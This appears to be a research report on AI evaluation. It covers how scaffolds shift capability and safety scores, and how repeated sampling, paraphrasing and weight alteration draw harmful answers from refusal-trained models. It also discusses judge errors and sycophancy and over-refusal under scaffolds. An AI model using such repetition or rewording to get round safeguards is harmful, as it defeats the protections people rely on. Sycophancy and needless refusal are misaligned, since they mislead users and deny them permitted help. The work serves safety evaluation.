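The two better scaffolds outperformed ReAct without using more computation. On Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt and produced the most output, while Planner-Actor-Rater averaged about 9 calls and planner-then-executor about 6. In runs where a tool call failed, ReAct reached a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. An evaluator who only raised ReAct's token budget might have missed the improvement from changing the scaffold.

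#### A failed prediction about stronger models

Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. If so, the elicitation gap should shrink as models improve.

On Level 1, with the interrupted runs excluded, the gap fell across the three Claude models as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. A statistical test confirmed that the scaffold's effect differs between models, but not in the predicted direction.

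One possible reason is that Opus 4.7 had little room to improve on Level 1, where it scored between 81% and 84% with every scaffold, while a poor scaffold could hold it back more on harder questions. The results do not show that stronger models are generally more sensitive to the scaffold either, because GPT-5.5 is also strong and its scores differed little between scaffolds on both levels.

A prediction that planning first would help most with questions about attached documents also failed. But only 16 questions had such attachments, and several models got nearly all or very few of them right.

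### One frozen model at 33%, 49% and 62%

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) contains an often-cited example of a large elicitation gap. The paper tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified with a deliberately simple scaffold that provided a command line, Python and a file editor, and allowed at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks with this scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 62.2%.

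This comparison is uncontrolled, because the best entries on the public leaderboard typically used more computation, and many had instructions written for this benchmark, such as separate prompts for locating a bug and writing a test. The 29 points therefore reflect resampling, selection and tuning to the test as well as better scaffolding. They still measure what people got from the model in practice, at least on these tasks.

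Anthropic reported 49% with its own scaffold when it released this version in October 2024. Within about ten weeks, the outside developer had announced 62.2%, so an evaluator who relied on Anthropic's figure would have underestimated the score by 13 points.

Pimpale and colleagues made a separate forecast from each kind of score. They predicted that the best model of January 2026 would score 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available one, and that simple scaffolds would reach 90% almost two years after the best ones.

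Simple scaffolds in fact improved much faster. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, and 77.6% with OpenHands, a far more elaborate one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same survey lists scores from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent differs from the scaffold Pimpale and colleagues used and lacks their 50-message limit, so part of the improvement may come from a better simple scaffold. Still, elaborate scaffolding now seems to add little on this benchmark.

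A more recent test had a similar result. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and concluded that the scaffold mainly affected cost. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that added complexity brings diminishing returns.

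A small gap can also mean that few people have worked on better scaffolds. For Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 percentage points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues think this is probably because developers had put far less effort into scaffolds for Cybench.

### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

If a new scaffold raised every model's score by a similar amount, evaluators could still trust the order of the models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) is a common source for the claim that rankings hold while scores shift. It tests whether an agent's results on some of a benchmark's tasks can predict its result on the full benchmark, using eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

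In one test, Ndzomga fitted the predictions on agents from all scaffolds but one, then applied them to agents with the remaining scaffold. With the best task-selection method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 means identical order. The predictions accounted for 65% of the variation in scores, down from 90% when the fitting data could include other agents with the same scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, the predicted scores were less accurate than guessing the average score for every agent, but the ranking correlation stayed above 0.90.

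The scaffold may not be the main cause of the drop, because the predictions accounted for even less of the variation (54%) when Ndzomga instead held out a random fifth of the agents.

More importantly, the study ranks agents, meaning combinations of a model and a scaffold, and each prediction uses some of that agent's own results. It shows that agents that do well on some tasks tend to do well on the others, but a model could still move up or down the ranking with a different scaffold.

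Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, test this directly with nearly 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks. They separate differences between models that persist across scaffolds from advantages that a particular model gets from a particular scaffold. If V is the variance of the persistent differences and W the variance of the scaffold-specific advantages, the agreement between the rankings from two scaffolds is, with enough tasks,

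V / (V + W)

A value of 1 means that changing the scaffold never changes the ranking of models, and a value near 0 means that the ranking under one scaffold barely predicts the ranking under another. The estimates ranged from 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research, to 0.15 on Online Mind2Web. Ndzomga found stable rankings of agents on Online Mind2Web, where Hardy and colleagues found very unstable rankings of models.

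These estimates are imprecise because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of any benchmark's model ranking by at most about 0.1, so an evaluator who wants to compare models needs to test them under more scaffolds.

In Starace's results, Sonnet 4.6 with Planner-Actor-Rater outscored the stronger Opus 4.7 with ReAct on Level 2. Sonnet scored 62%, even with the interrupted runs counted as wrong, and Opus scored 56%.

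Scaffolds also change which tasks a model solves, even when the total stays the same. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of CORE-Bench, gives an example of how this happens. Claude Opus 4.5 read results from images 3% of the time with Claude Code and 62% of the time with a scaffold called CORE-Agent.

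A user who can check answers can exploit these differences. If two scaffolds each solve 60% of tasks, but only 45% of all tasks are solved by both, running both solves 75%. Comparing only their averages would suggest that the choice of scaffold makes no difference.

### Why the measured gaps differ

The results probably differ mostly because the baselines differed in quality. METR compared commercial products with scaffolds that it had developed over years. According to Starace, METR had spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for just two of the models in its original time-horizon study. Starace's baseline was an unmodified public scaffold with different tools, and Pimpale and colleagues deliberately kept theirs simple. A new scaffold can improve little on a good one, so METR's result does not contradict the other two.

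The scaffold's effect also depends on the type of task. Developers train recent models extensively on programming with a command line, and a simple loop already gives a model everything it needs for that. Success at web research depends more on how the scaffold presents pages and what it keeps of them. In a small test of three models and four scaffolds on customer-service tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score from 40% to 67%. The difference was four of 15 tasks, and repeating a single run could change a score by 13 points, so the result is weak evidence about the size of the effect. However, the ReAct scaffold did worst with all three models.

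These experiments also tested agents working alone. METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking and correcting the work along the way. A product designed for interactive use can score no better than a plain loop in an autonomous test and still be much more useful to a person. Autonomous scores may therefore understate what a skilled attacker could do with the same model and product.

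### Keeping tuning out of the test

Trying many scaffolds on the test itself inflates the final score, just as tuning prompts on it does. Suppose that 20 scaffolds are equally good and each solves half of all tasks. On a test of 50 tasks, chance moves each score by about 7 points. If these chance variations are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 63% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the model's ability by 13 points, since the winning scaffold will average 50% on new tasks.

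Scaffolds can also contain test material. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a finding that an official scaffold for the airline tasks of tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, loads worked examples that overlap with the test. A high score with that scaffold could partly reflect copying from those examples.

The protocol for elicitation experiments that AISI's *Science of Evaluations* team published in July 2025 addresses such problems. It is a checklist for researchers who are trying to improve a model's performance:

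- Before the main experiment, they establish a suitable baseline, decide on the type of analysis and run a small pilot study. The experiments above show how much the choice of baseline affects the measured gain.
- They keep test material out of the tuning and allow for differences between the tasks used for tuning and those used for the final test. In the example of the 20 scaffolds, they would pick the winner on one set of tasks and report its score on another.
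- They look for egregious failures and fix them. METR did this when its scoring program rejected correct answers from Claude Code and Codex because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.
- They report failed attempts as well as successful ones, in a consistent format. Otherwise, colleagues would see one successful scaffold and not the 19 others.

AISI treats the writing of prompts and scaffolds as partly a craft, with norms that are still changing.

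AISI uses the same experiments to represent different attackers, who vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A novice may do no more than type requests into a finished product, while a well-funded group can build a multi-agent scaffold for one purpose. A frozen model therefore has several relevant scores, and an evaluator has to decide which attacker the safety case covers before choosing the scaffold.

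## Experiments that repeat harmful requests many times

The simplest search a user can run against a model's safety training is to send the same request again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested this with 313 plainly worded requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of requests that a model should refuse. The researchers used five open models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights, all trained to refuse such requests.

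The researchers first took one answer per request, with the model always choosing the most probable next token. They then drew 10,000 answers per request at a temperature of 1, more than 15 million in all, and used a judge model to grade them.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
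| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These percentages count requests, not answers, so even a model that almost always refuses can have a high figure in the right-hand column.

The two columns also differ in randomness, so part of the rise could come from random sampling itself rather than repetition. But the number of requests that got a harmful answer kept rising as the researchers sampled each model more times, which only repetition can explain.

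More samples also changed which model looked safer. At first, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B. After 1,000 samples per request the order had reversed, and by 10,000 Llama was ten points worse. An evaluator choosing between the two would need to know how many attempts to expect.

### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers per request takes too much compute for routine testing. The researchers reduced this number with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for measuring rare events. The evaluator samples from a different source in which the event is common, then corrects for the difference.

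Here the other source is an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily. Each harmful answer from the copy receives a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. With k samples, the estimate of the original model's harmful rate is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge flags answer xᵢ and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the answer's probabilities under the original and the copy. On average the estimate equals the true rate if the copy can produce every answer the original can.

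Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy once in ten. A sample of 500 answers from the original would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. A sample of 500 from the copy would contain about 50 harmful answers. Their average weight would be 1/1,000, so the estimate would be 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000.

If all the weights were equal, this would replace more than 500,000 direct samples, but they vary widely, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate. A more heavily altered copy gives more harmful answers but also more uneven weights, so the researchers tried a range of settings on a tenth of the requests and kept the best. The method then matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for two milder faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, and helped most when the fault was rare.

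The comparison excluded requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 direct samples. The method still produces estimates for these requests, some as low as a few in a trillion, but 10,000 direct samples are too few to confirm them.

Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the weights, so outside evaluators cannot use it on a closed model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the altered copy by sampling only from the original model. The method keeps moving the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event, but identifying those answers is difficult. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a perfect guide would give the probability that each unfinished answer ends in the event, and before the first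 token that probability is the number the evaluator is trying to estimate.

### Small changes of wording

Because its estimates took less compute, *Tail Risks* could also test rewordings. Another model, Grok-3, wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, which were not designed to trick the model under test. Some paraphrases changed the estimated harmful rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase.

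The researchers checked this by direct sampling. For each of 100 requests, they sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimated rate. With the paraphrase, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

A user would not know in advance which of the 25 paraphrases was worst, but could try each one 100 times. With Llama-3.1-8B, those 2,500 attempts would succeed on at least 61% of requests, the rate the worst paraphrase achieved alone. Repeating the original wording took 10,000 attempts to reach 74% on the full set. Someone with a fixed number of attempts would probably do better by varying the wording than by repeating it, so a test that only repeats requests understates what a persistent user can get.

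### Retesting after a standard benchmark

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a standard safety test with deeper sampling of the same 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The standard test took three answers per prompt at temperature zero. The deeper test took 100 answers per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

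GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma looked almost equally safe on the standard test, with scores of 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. In the deeper test at temperature zero, GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%. Much depends on what counts as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Also answers that do not explicitly refuse | 1.7% | 19.5% |
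| Also incoherent answers | 7.8% | 19.5% |

Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were gibberish. Most of Gemma's were answers that avoided direct harmful instructions without clearly refusing.

Deeper sampling cannot explain the whole contrast with the benchmark scores, so some other difference between the two tests must explain part of it. Drawing more answers makes an average failure rate more precise, but not higher. The standard test gave half credit for a missing refusal and none for a harmful answer, so Gemma's failures in the deeper test correspond to a score of about 0.88. Chance is unlikely to explain why the standard test gave 0.978 on the same prompts.

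A shorter paper on largely the same experiments, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports similar results. With only three answers per prompt, three of the models already failed 7–11% of the time and the fourth failed 32% of the time. With more answers per prompt, the share of prompts that never produced a failure fell for every model. (The paper gives the number of prompts as about 225, although 18 categories of five prompts make 90.)

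The shorter paper also reports that deeper sampling changed the ranking of the models. The published figures for GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma do not show a change, because GPT-OSS-20B is ahead on the benchmark and under all three definitions of failure. The reversal between Llama and Qwen is better evidence that rankings can change.

#### The effect of temperature

In a preliminary test on Gemma alone, Broadwater found that the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main test, three of the four models had roughly the same failure rate at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 0.8, while GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% to 3%. The shorter paper's statement that failures rise with temperature therefore does not hold across the four models.

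An average can stay the same while responses to individual prompts become less predictable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models sometimes refused and sometimes answered the same prompt. Depending on the model, this happened with 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature zero and 12% to 24% at temperature 1. Some of these switches occurred only because the judge changed its verdict, including at least nine of one model's 81 switches at temperature zero.

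*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) suggests that these switches can happen when an answer starts differently from the usual refusal, because the rest of it can then differ too. Refusals are highly uniform, and 87 of the 91 that one Qwen model gave to a set of harmful prompts began with the same few words. At a temperature of 2, far above normal use, 43% of answers to refused prompts departed from the usual opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer began with any known refusal phrase.

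### Majority votes

In all these experiments one bad answer was enough to count against the model. A system can instead use repeated answers to outvote mistakes. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers independently at a fixed rate, and someone draws 21 of them:

| Harmful share of single answers | At least one of 21 is harmful | Most of the 21 are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | about one in a million |
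| 60% | virtually 100% | 83% |

The same 21 answers can make a product much safer or much more dangerous, depending on how it combines them. Voting makes rare mistakes less likely, but it makes a mistake more likely if the model already makes it most of the time.

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested majority voting on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. They defined a high-risk error as a wrong choice that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement if someone acted on it. Eight models answered each question once with randomness off, and then several times, after which a majority vote decided the answer. Most models gave 20 answers for the vote, but two large DeepSeek models gave five and three.

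| Information supplied | High-risk errors, one answer | High-risk errors, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Retrieved reference material | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Expert notes with one distracting sentence | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Across 1,600 answers (eight models answering 200 questions each), the first improvement is about five fewer errors and the second about eight. Averaged over all models and conditions, the changes were about as large as their standard errors, so the true benefit could be zero.

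Each model nearly always gave the same answer when asked again, so voting could correct little. When three different models voted, all three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions, and the combined answer was on average no better than the best single model's. Better information helped far more. In a separate comparison of 34 models, notes from a clinician who knew the right answer cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%.

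These results concern questions with fixed options and errors that a model makes consistently. Voting might help more against the rare harmful answers in the *Tail Risks* experiment, because most of the 10,000 answers were acceptable. To vote on free-text answers, a system would first have to sort them into groups, such as refusals and non-refusals.

### How judge errors accumulate

Repetition makes a judge's rare mistakes likely too. One false alarm per 10,000 harmless answers would be enough to flag about 63% of requests in the *Tail Risks* experiment, almost exactly the result for Qwen2.5-7B. The at-least-once formula gives the error rate that would produce each model's result even if it had never given a harmful answer:

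| Model | Requests flagged after 10,000 answers | Judge error rate that would suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.5% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0% | 1 in 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9% | 1 in 9,800 |
| Phi-4 | 27.1% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 17.9% | 1 in 51,000 |

The table also limits how unreliable the judge can have been. For 82% of the requests put to Olmo-3-7B, it flagged none of the 10,000 answers to each request, so it must be very reliable on plain refusals. Random errors also cannot explain the results with fewer samples. With 100 answers per request, a random error rate of 1 in 10,000 would lead the judge to flag an answer to only 1% of requests, but it did so for 17% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B with the original wording. The flagged answers must include either real failures or mistakes that recur on particular requests.

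Only people who read the answers can distinguish these. The judge was a small model that the creators of StrongREJECT had fine-tuned for the purpose. The *Tail Risks* paper acknowledges that judges make mistakes but reports no human check of the answers the judge flagged.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides such a check for the same judge at effectively the same threshold. People read 6,642 answers that the judge had flagged as harmful and agreed that only 1,437 (22%) were. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its counts are clear.) The answers came from four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and were responses to several automated attacks and to plain requests. Attacks can produce strange text that confuses a judge, so the 22% does not transfer directly to plain requests.

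Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because on some types of request almost all of them agreed on the wrong verdict. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged answer had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, a set of ten would include at least one truly harmful answer 92% of the time. This estimate is optimistic, because a judge that misreads one answer to a request may well misread the next.

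Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the measured success rate can depend on the judge. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old open model, 100 times each. With one answer per request, all three of their judges recorded no successes. With 100 answers, a program that looked for refusal phrases counted success on every request, a trained classifier on 80% and a larger language model on 50%. One author's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. The phrase check had counted some incoherent answers as successes. Even the lowest figure is far above zero, which supports the finding that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing the same request.

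In Broadwater's study, GPT-4o-mini graded 72,620 answers, and a manual review covered 100 of them. Even if the review had found no grading errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. A few grading mistakes can inflate the count of prompts with at least one failure, but they matter less for an average failure rate. Wind and colleagues largely avoided this problem because a radiologist labelled every answer option in advance and a second radiologist independently relabelled them all.

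Ordinary validation studies are also too small to rule out rare errors. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), experts checked 270 answers and found that the judge had wrongly flagged about ten and missed 26. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, the judge flagged 43 of 314 answers that people considered safe. To show that its false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, a judge would have to score about 30,000 harmless answers without a false alarm.

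Checking the *Tail Risks* table would take much less work, because a request belongs in the right-hand column if at least one of its 10,000 answers is harmful. Someone could read the highest-scoring flagged answers to each request and stop at the first one that is actually harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, this would mean looking at only 56 requests.

### Whether one harmful answer is useful

Even when the judge's verdict is correct, the answer might not help anyone do harm. The StrongREJECT judge is instructed to check whether an answer contains specific and correct information, but a model with about 2 billion weights can seldom determine whether technical instructions would work. The people who labelled answers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* deliberately counted instructions as harmful even if they would fail in practice.

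A user who repeats a request 10,000 times can discard the refusals with a simple program, but a novice still has to judge the remaining answers. If one answer in 10,000 is useful, and the user's scorer accepts it along with one in 10,000 of the useless answers, about half of the accepted answers will be useless.

Nguyen and colleagues note that the risk from repeated sampling depends on the type of harm. Help with a dangerous technical task has to be correct. Harassing text may do damage by itself, and the person who asked for it can see at once whether it is usable. Repeated sampling is therefore a more direct risk for threats and defamation than for technical instructions that the user cannot test.

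### Leading models with added safeguards

A developer that serves a model through its own website or interface can add protections around it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three layers: a classifier that can stop a request before or during generation, the model's own refusal, and a filter on the finished answer. The classifier blocked 17.4% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones when they were sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for about three quarters of the refusals. Because the prompts were harmless, these figures do not measure protection against real misuse, but they show that a test of the model alone may miss much of how the service behaves.

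These layers can make repeated attempts less effective. A classifier that blocks a request because of its wording will probably block the same wording again, so 10,000 attempts may be little better than one. With a filter on answers, an attempt succeeds only if the model complies and the filter misses the harmful answer. If the model complies once in 10,000 attempts and the filter independently misses one harmful answer in 100, one attempt in a million succeeds, and 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of producing a success. The two failures may not be independent, however, because an unusual answer could get past both the model's refusals and the filter.

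Anthropic set a wide safety margin for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a leading model from June 2026, so that they pass only requests that look clearly safe. The underlying models still vary, and in Anthropic's own tests the later Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) improved its behaviour.

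*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with hundreds of thousands of automated attacks. The models resisted most of them. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models agreed, which guards against isolated errors better than using a single judge. But the attacks covered 7,826 harmful aims, so each aim received fewer than 130 attempts on average with all three models combined. That many attempts provides little evidence about harmful answers that appear once in 10,000 attempts.

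The *Tail Risks* percentages therefore do not apply to leading services. They come from small open models, where repetition matters least to a deliberate attacker. Anyone who has a model's weights can alter the model, as the researchers did, and get harmful answers far more often than once in thousands of attempts. Repetition matters more for models whose weights users cannot change, but experiments with thousands of identical requests provide the least evidence about those models.

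## Experiments on safety scores under scaffolds and longer reasoning

Evaluators usually test a model's safety with one prompt and one answer, but many products run the model inside a scaffold. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether scaffolds change safety scores by putting the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds. The models were GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

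The three scaffolds were:

- ReAct, the simple loop of actions and results, here with only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt.
- A critic scaffold. The model answers, a second copy checks the answer for bias, flattery and errors, and the first copy may revise it once.
- Map-reduce. The model splits the question into sub-questions, separate copies called workers answer them, and a final call combines the results.

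The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ has 800 questions on social bias, and TruthfulQA has 817 on common misconceptions. The third, drawn from XSTest and OR-Bench, has 375 harmless requests that the model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse. The fourth has 500 opinion questions that test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. All except the XSTest and OR-Bench requests are multiple-choice.

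Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis publicly before collecting data. The original sycophancy questions turned out to test facts about AI, so Gringras replaced them through an addendum. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. Gemini has no sycophancy results because an older Gemini model had answered those questions.

### Equivalence testing and the average effects

Across the four benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers counted as safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% under map-reduce.

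An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. Gringras set that limit in advance at 2 percentage points. The method combines two tests, one against a fall of 2 points or more and one against a rise that large. Both succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2. An ordinary significance test checks only whether a true difference of zero could explain the data. A result of "not significant" doesn't prove that two conditions are alike, because a small study can miss a large difference.

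ReAct (interval −1.2 to −0.3) and the critic (−1.4 to −0.3) probably both lowered the average score slightly, but by less than the limit. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The averages conceal larger changes on individual benchmarks. An asterisk marks the results that passed the equivalence test.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
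| BBQ (bias) | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusal) | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |

The critic passed the test on average largely because a gain on TruthfulQA offset a loss on BBQ. Without TruthfulQA, the critic would lower the average score by about 3 points, which is outside the limit.

The drop in BBQ score with the critic looks more like excess caution than prejudice. In some BBQ questions the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the right choice is to say so. The critic raised accuracy on these from 96.8% to 98.6%, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the passage does contain the answer.

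In a follow-up, Gringras ran a chain of four calls with review instructions of varying strength. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Strong instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2 to 22 points. On questions with a clear answer, they raised the share of "unknown" responses from 9.4% to 31.6%. Strong instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six models. The wording of the review therefore affected BBQ more than the extra calls did.

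Map-reduce's gain on the refusal benchmark is also weak evidence of improved safety, because three quarters of the requests are harmless and a model can raise its score by refusing less of everything. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 improved by refusing 37.1% of harmless requests, down from 57.1%, but Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

### How map-reduce changed the question

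Map-reduce handles a multiple-choice question in three steps:

1. One call receives the whole question, including the answer options, and writes sub-questions. One might ask for the relevant information in a passage.
2. Each worker answers one sub-question without seeing the original question.
3. A final call receives the original question, its options and the workers' answers, and picks an option.

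Gringras traced 150 of these runs. In 75 of them, the first call's input included answer options, but only 8 of the 423 worker prompts contained any. The workers therefore answered a different question from the benchmark's, and the final call had to match their answers to options that were missing from their prompts.

Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA with five models. Opus 4.6 had answered 189 of them safely when asked directly and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored, it answered 186 safely, recovering 91% of the loss. DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%, while Llama 4 recovered none. These shares are imprecise (the interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%). Gringras also instructed the workers to take the options into account, and that instruction may have contributed to the recovery.

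A small test with LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, gave a similar result. Its version of map-reduce showed workers the original question as well. DeepSeek's accuracy on 50 BBQ questions fell by 4 points, compared with 28 for Gringras's version.

Part of the 7.3-point drop therefore comes from the missing options, but the experiments can't establish how much. The drop still matters to anyone who deploys such a scaffold, because workers that lack context can give worse answers in a real product too. It is much weaker evidence that splitting a task makes a model more biased or less honest.

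### The effect of question format

Gringras measured the effect of question format by asking five models 220 questions both with and without answer options, collecting 4,400 answers. Ten of the questions were factual controls. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers to the others. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Benchmark | With options | Without options | Difference (points) |
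|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format changed the scores by about 5 to 20 points and also changed which model scored best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% with answer options, but Opus led by 75% to 60% without them.

These gaps include differences in grading, since a program matched the chosen letter to an answer key in the multiple-choice version, while a language model judged the open-ended answers. A lenient judge could therefore account for some of the apparent improvement in safety. An earlier version of the study used keywords to detect refusals on XSTest and OR-Bench, and Gringras found that this method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

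Removing the answer options raised scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, but map-reduce lowered both, so format alone can't explain the map-reduce results. A likelier cause is the mismatch between workers that answer without the options and a final call that has to choose one. When three workers each received the full question with its options, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100, the same number as when asked directly.

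### Shares of variance and opposite movements

Gringras calculated that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in whether an answer was safe, about 33 times as much as the choice of scaffold (0.5%). This difference doesn't show that scaffolds are unimportant.

The scaffold's share of the variance is small partly because of how it is calculated. Four equal groups with safe rates of 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6% have a variance between them of about 0.0009, while a yes-or-no outcome that is "safe" 74% of the time has a total variance of about 0.19. The ratio is a little under 0.5%, even though one scaffold produced an extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

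The benchmark's share is large because some benchmarks are much harder than others. Direct answers were safe 90.8% of the time on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy. Using easier sycophancy questions would reduce the benchmark's share without changing any model.

Averages across models can also hide opposite effects. Under map-reduce, the average sycophancy score barely changed. But the share of answers that resisted the user's view fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. The other three models changed by less than 5 points.

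One possible reason is that some sub-questions repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions. When they did, 74.6% of the final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% when they didn't. About half of Opus's runs included such sub-questions, but only a quarter of Llama's did. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, so the repetition may not be the cause.

A company that plans to use Opus with map-reduce would therefore learn little from the average of all models or from Llama's result. Gringras also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably one overall safety score would distinguish models across scaffolds and benchmarks. The estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so such a score could be nearly worthless or quite dependable.

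### What Gringras did not test

None of the benchmarks tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or hacking, or for deliberate misbehaviour, such as deceiving evaluators. None involves long autonomous tasks, and the models could not delete files, send messages or spend money in any of the runs.

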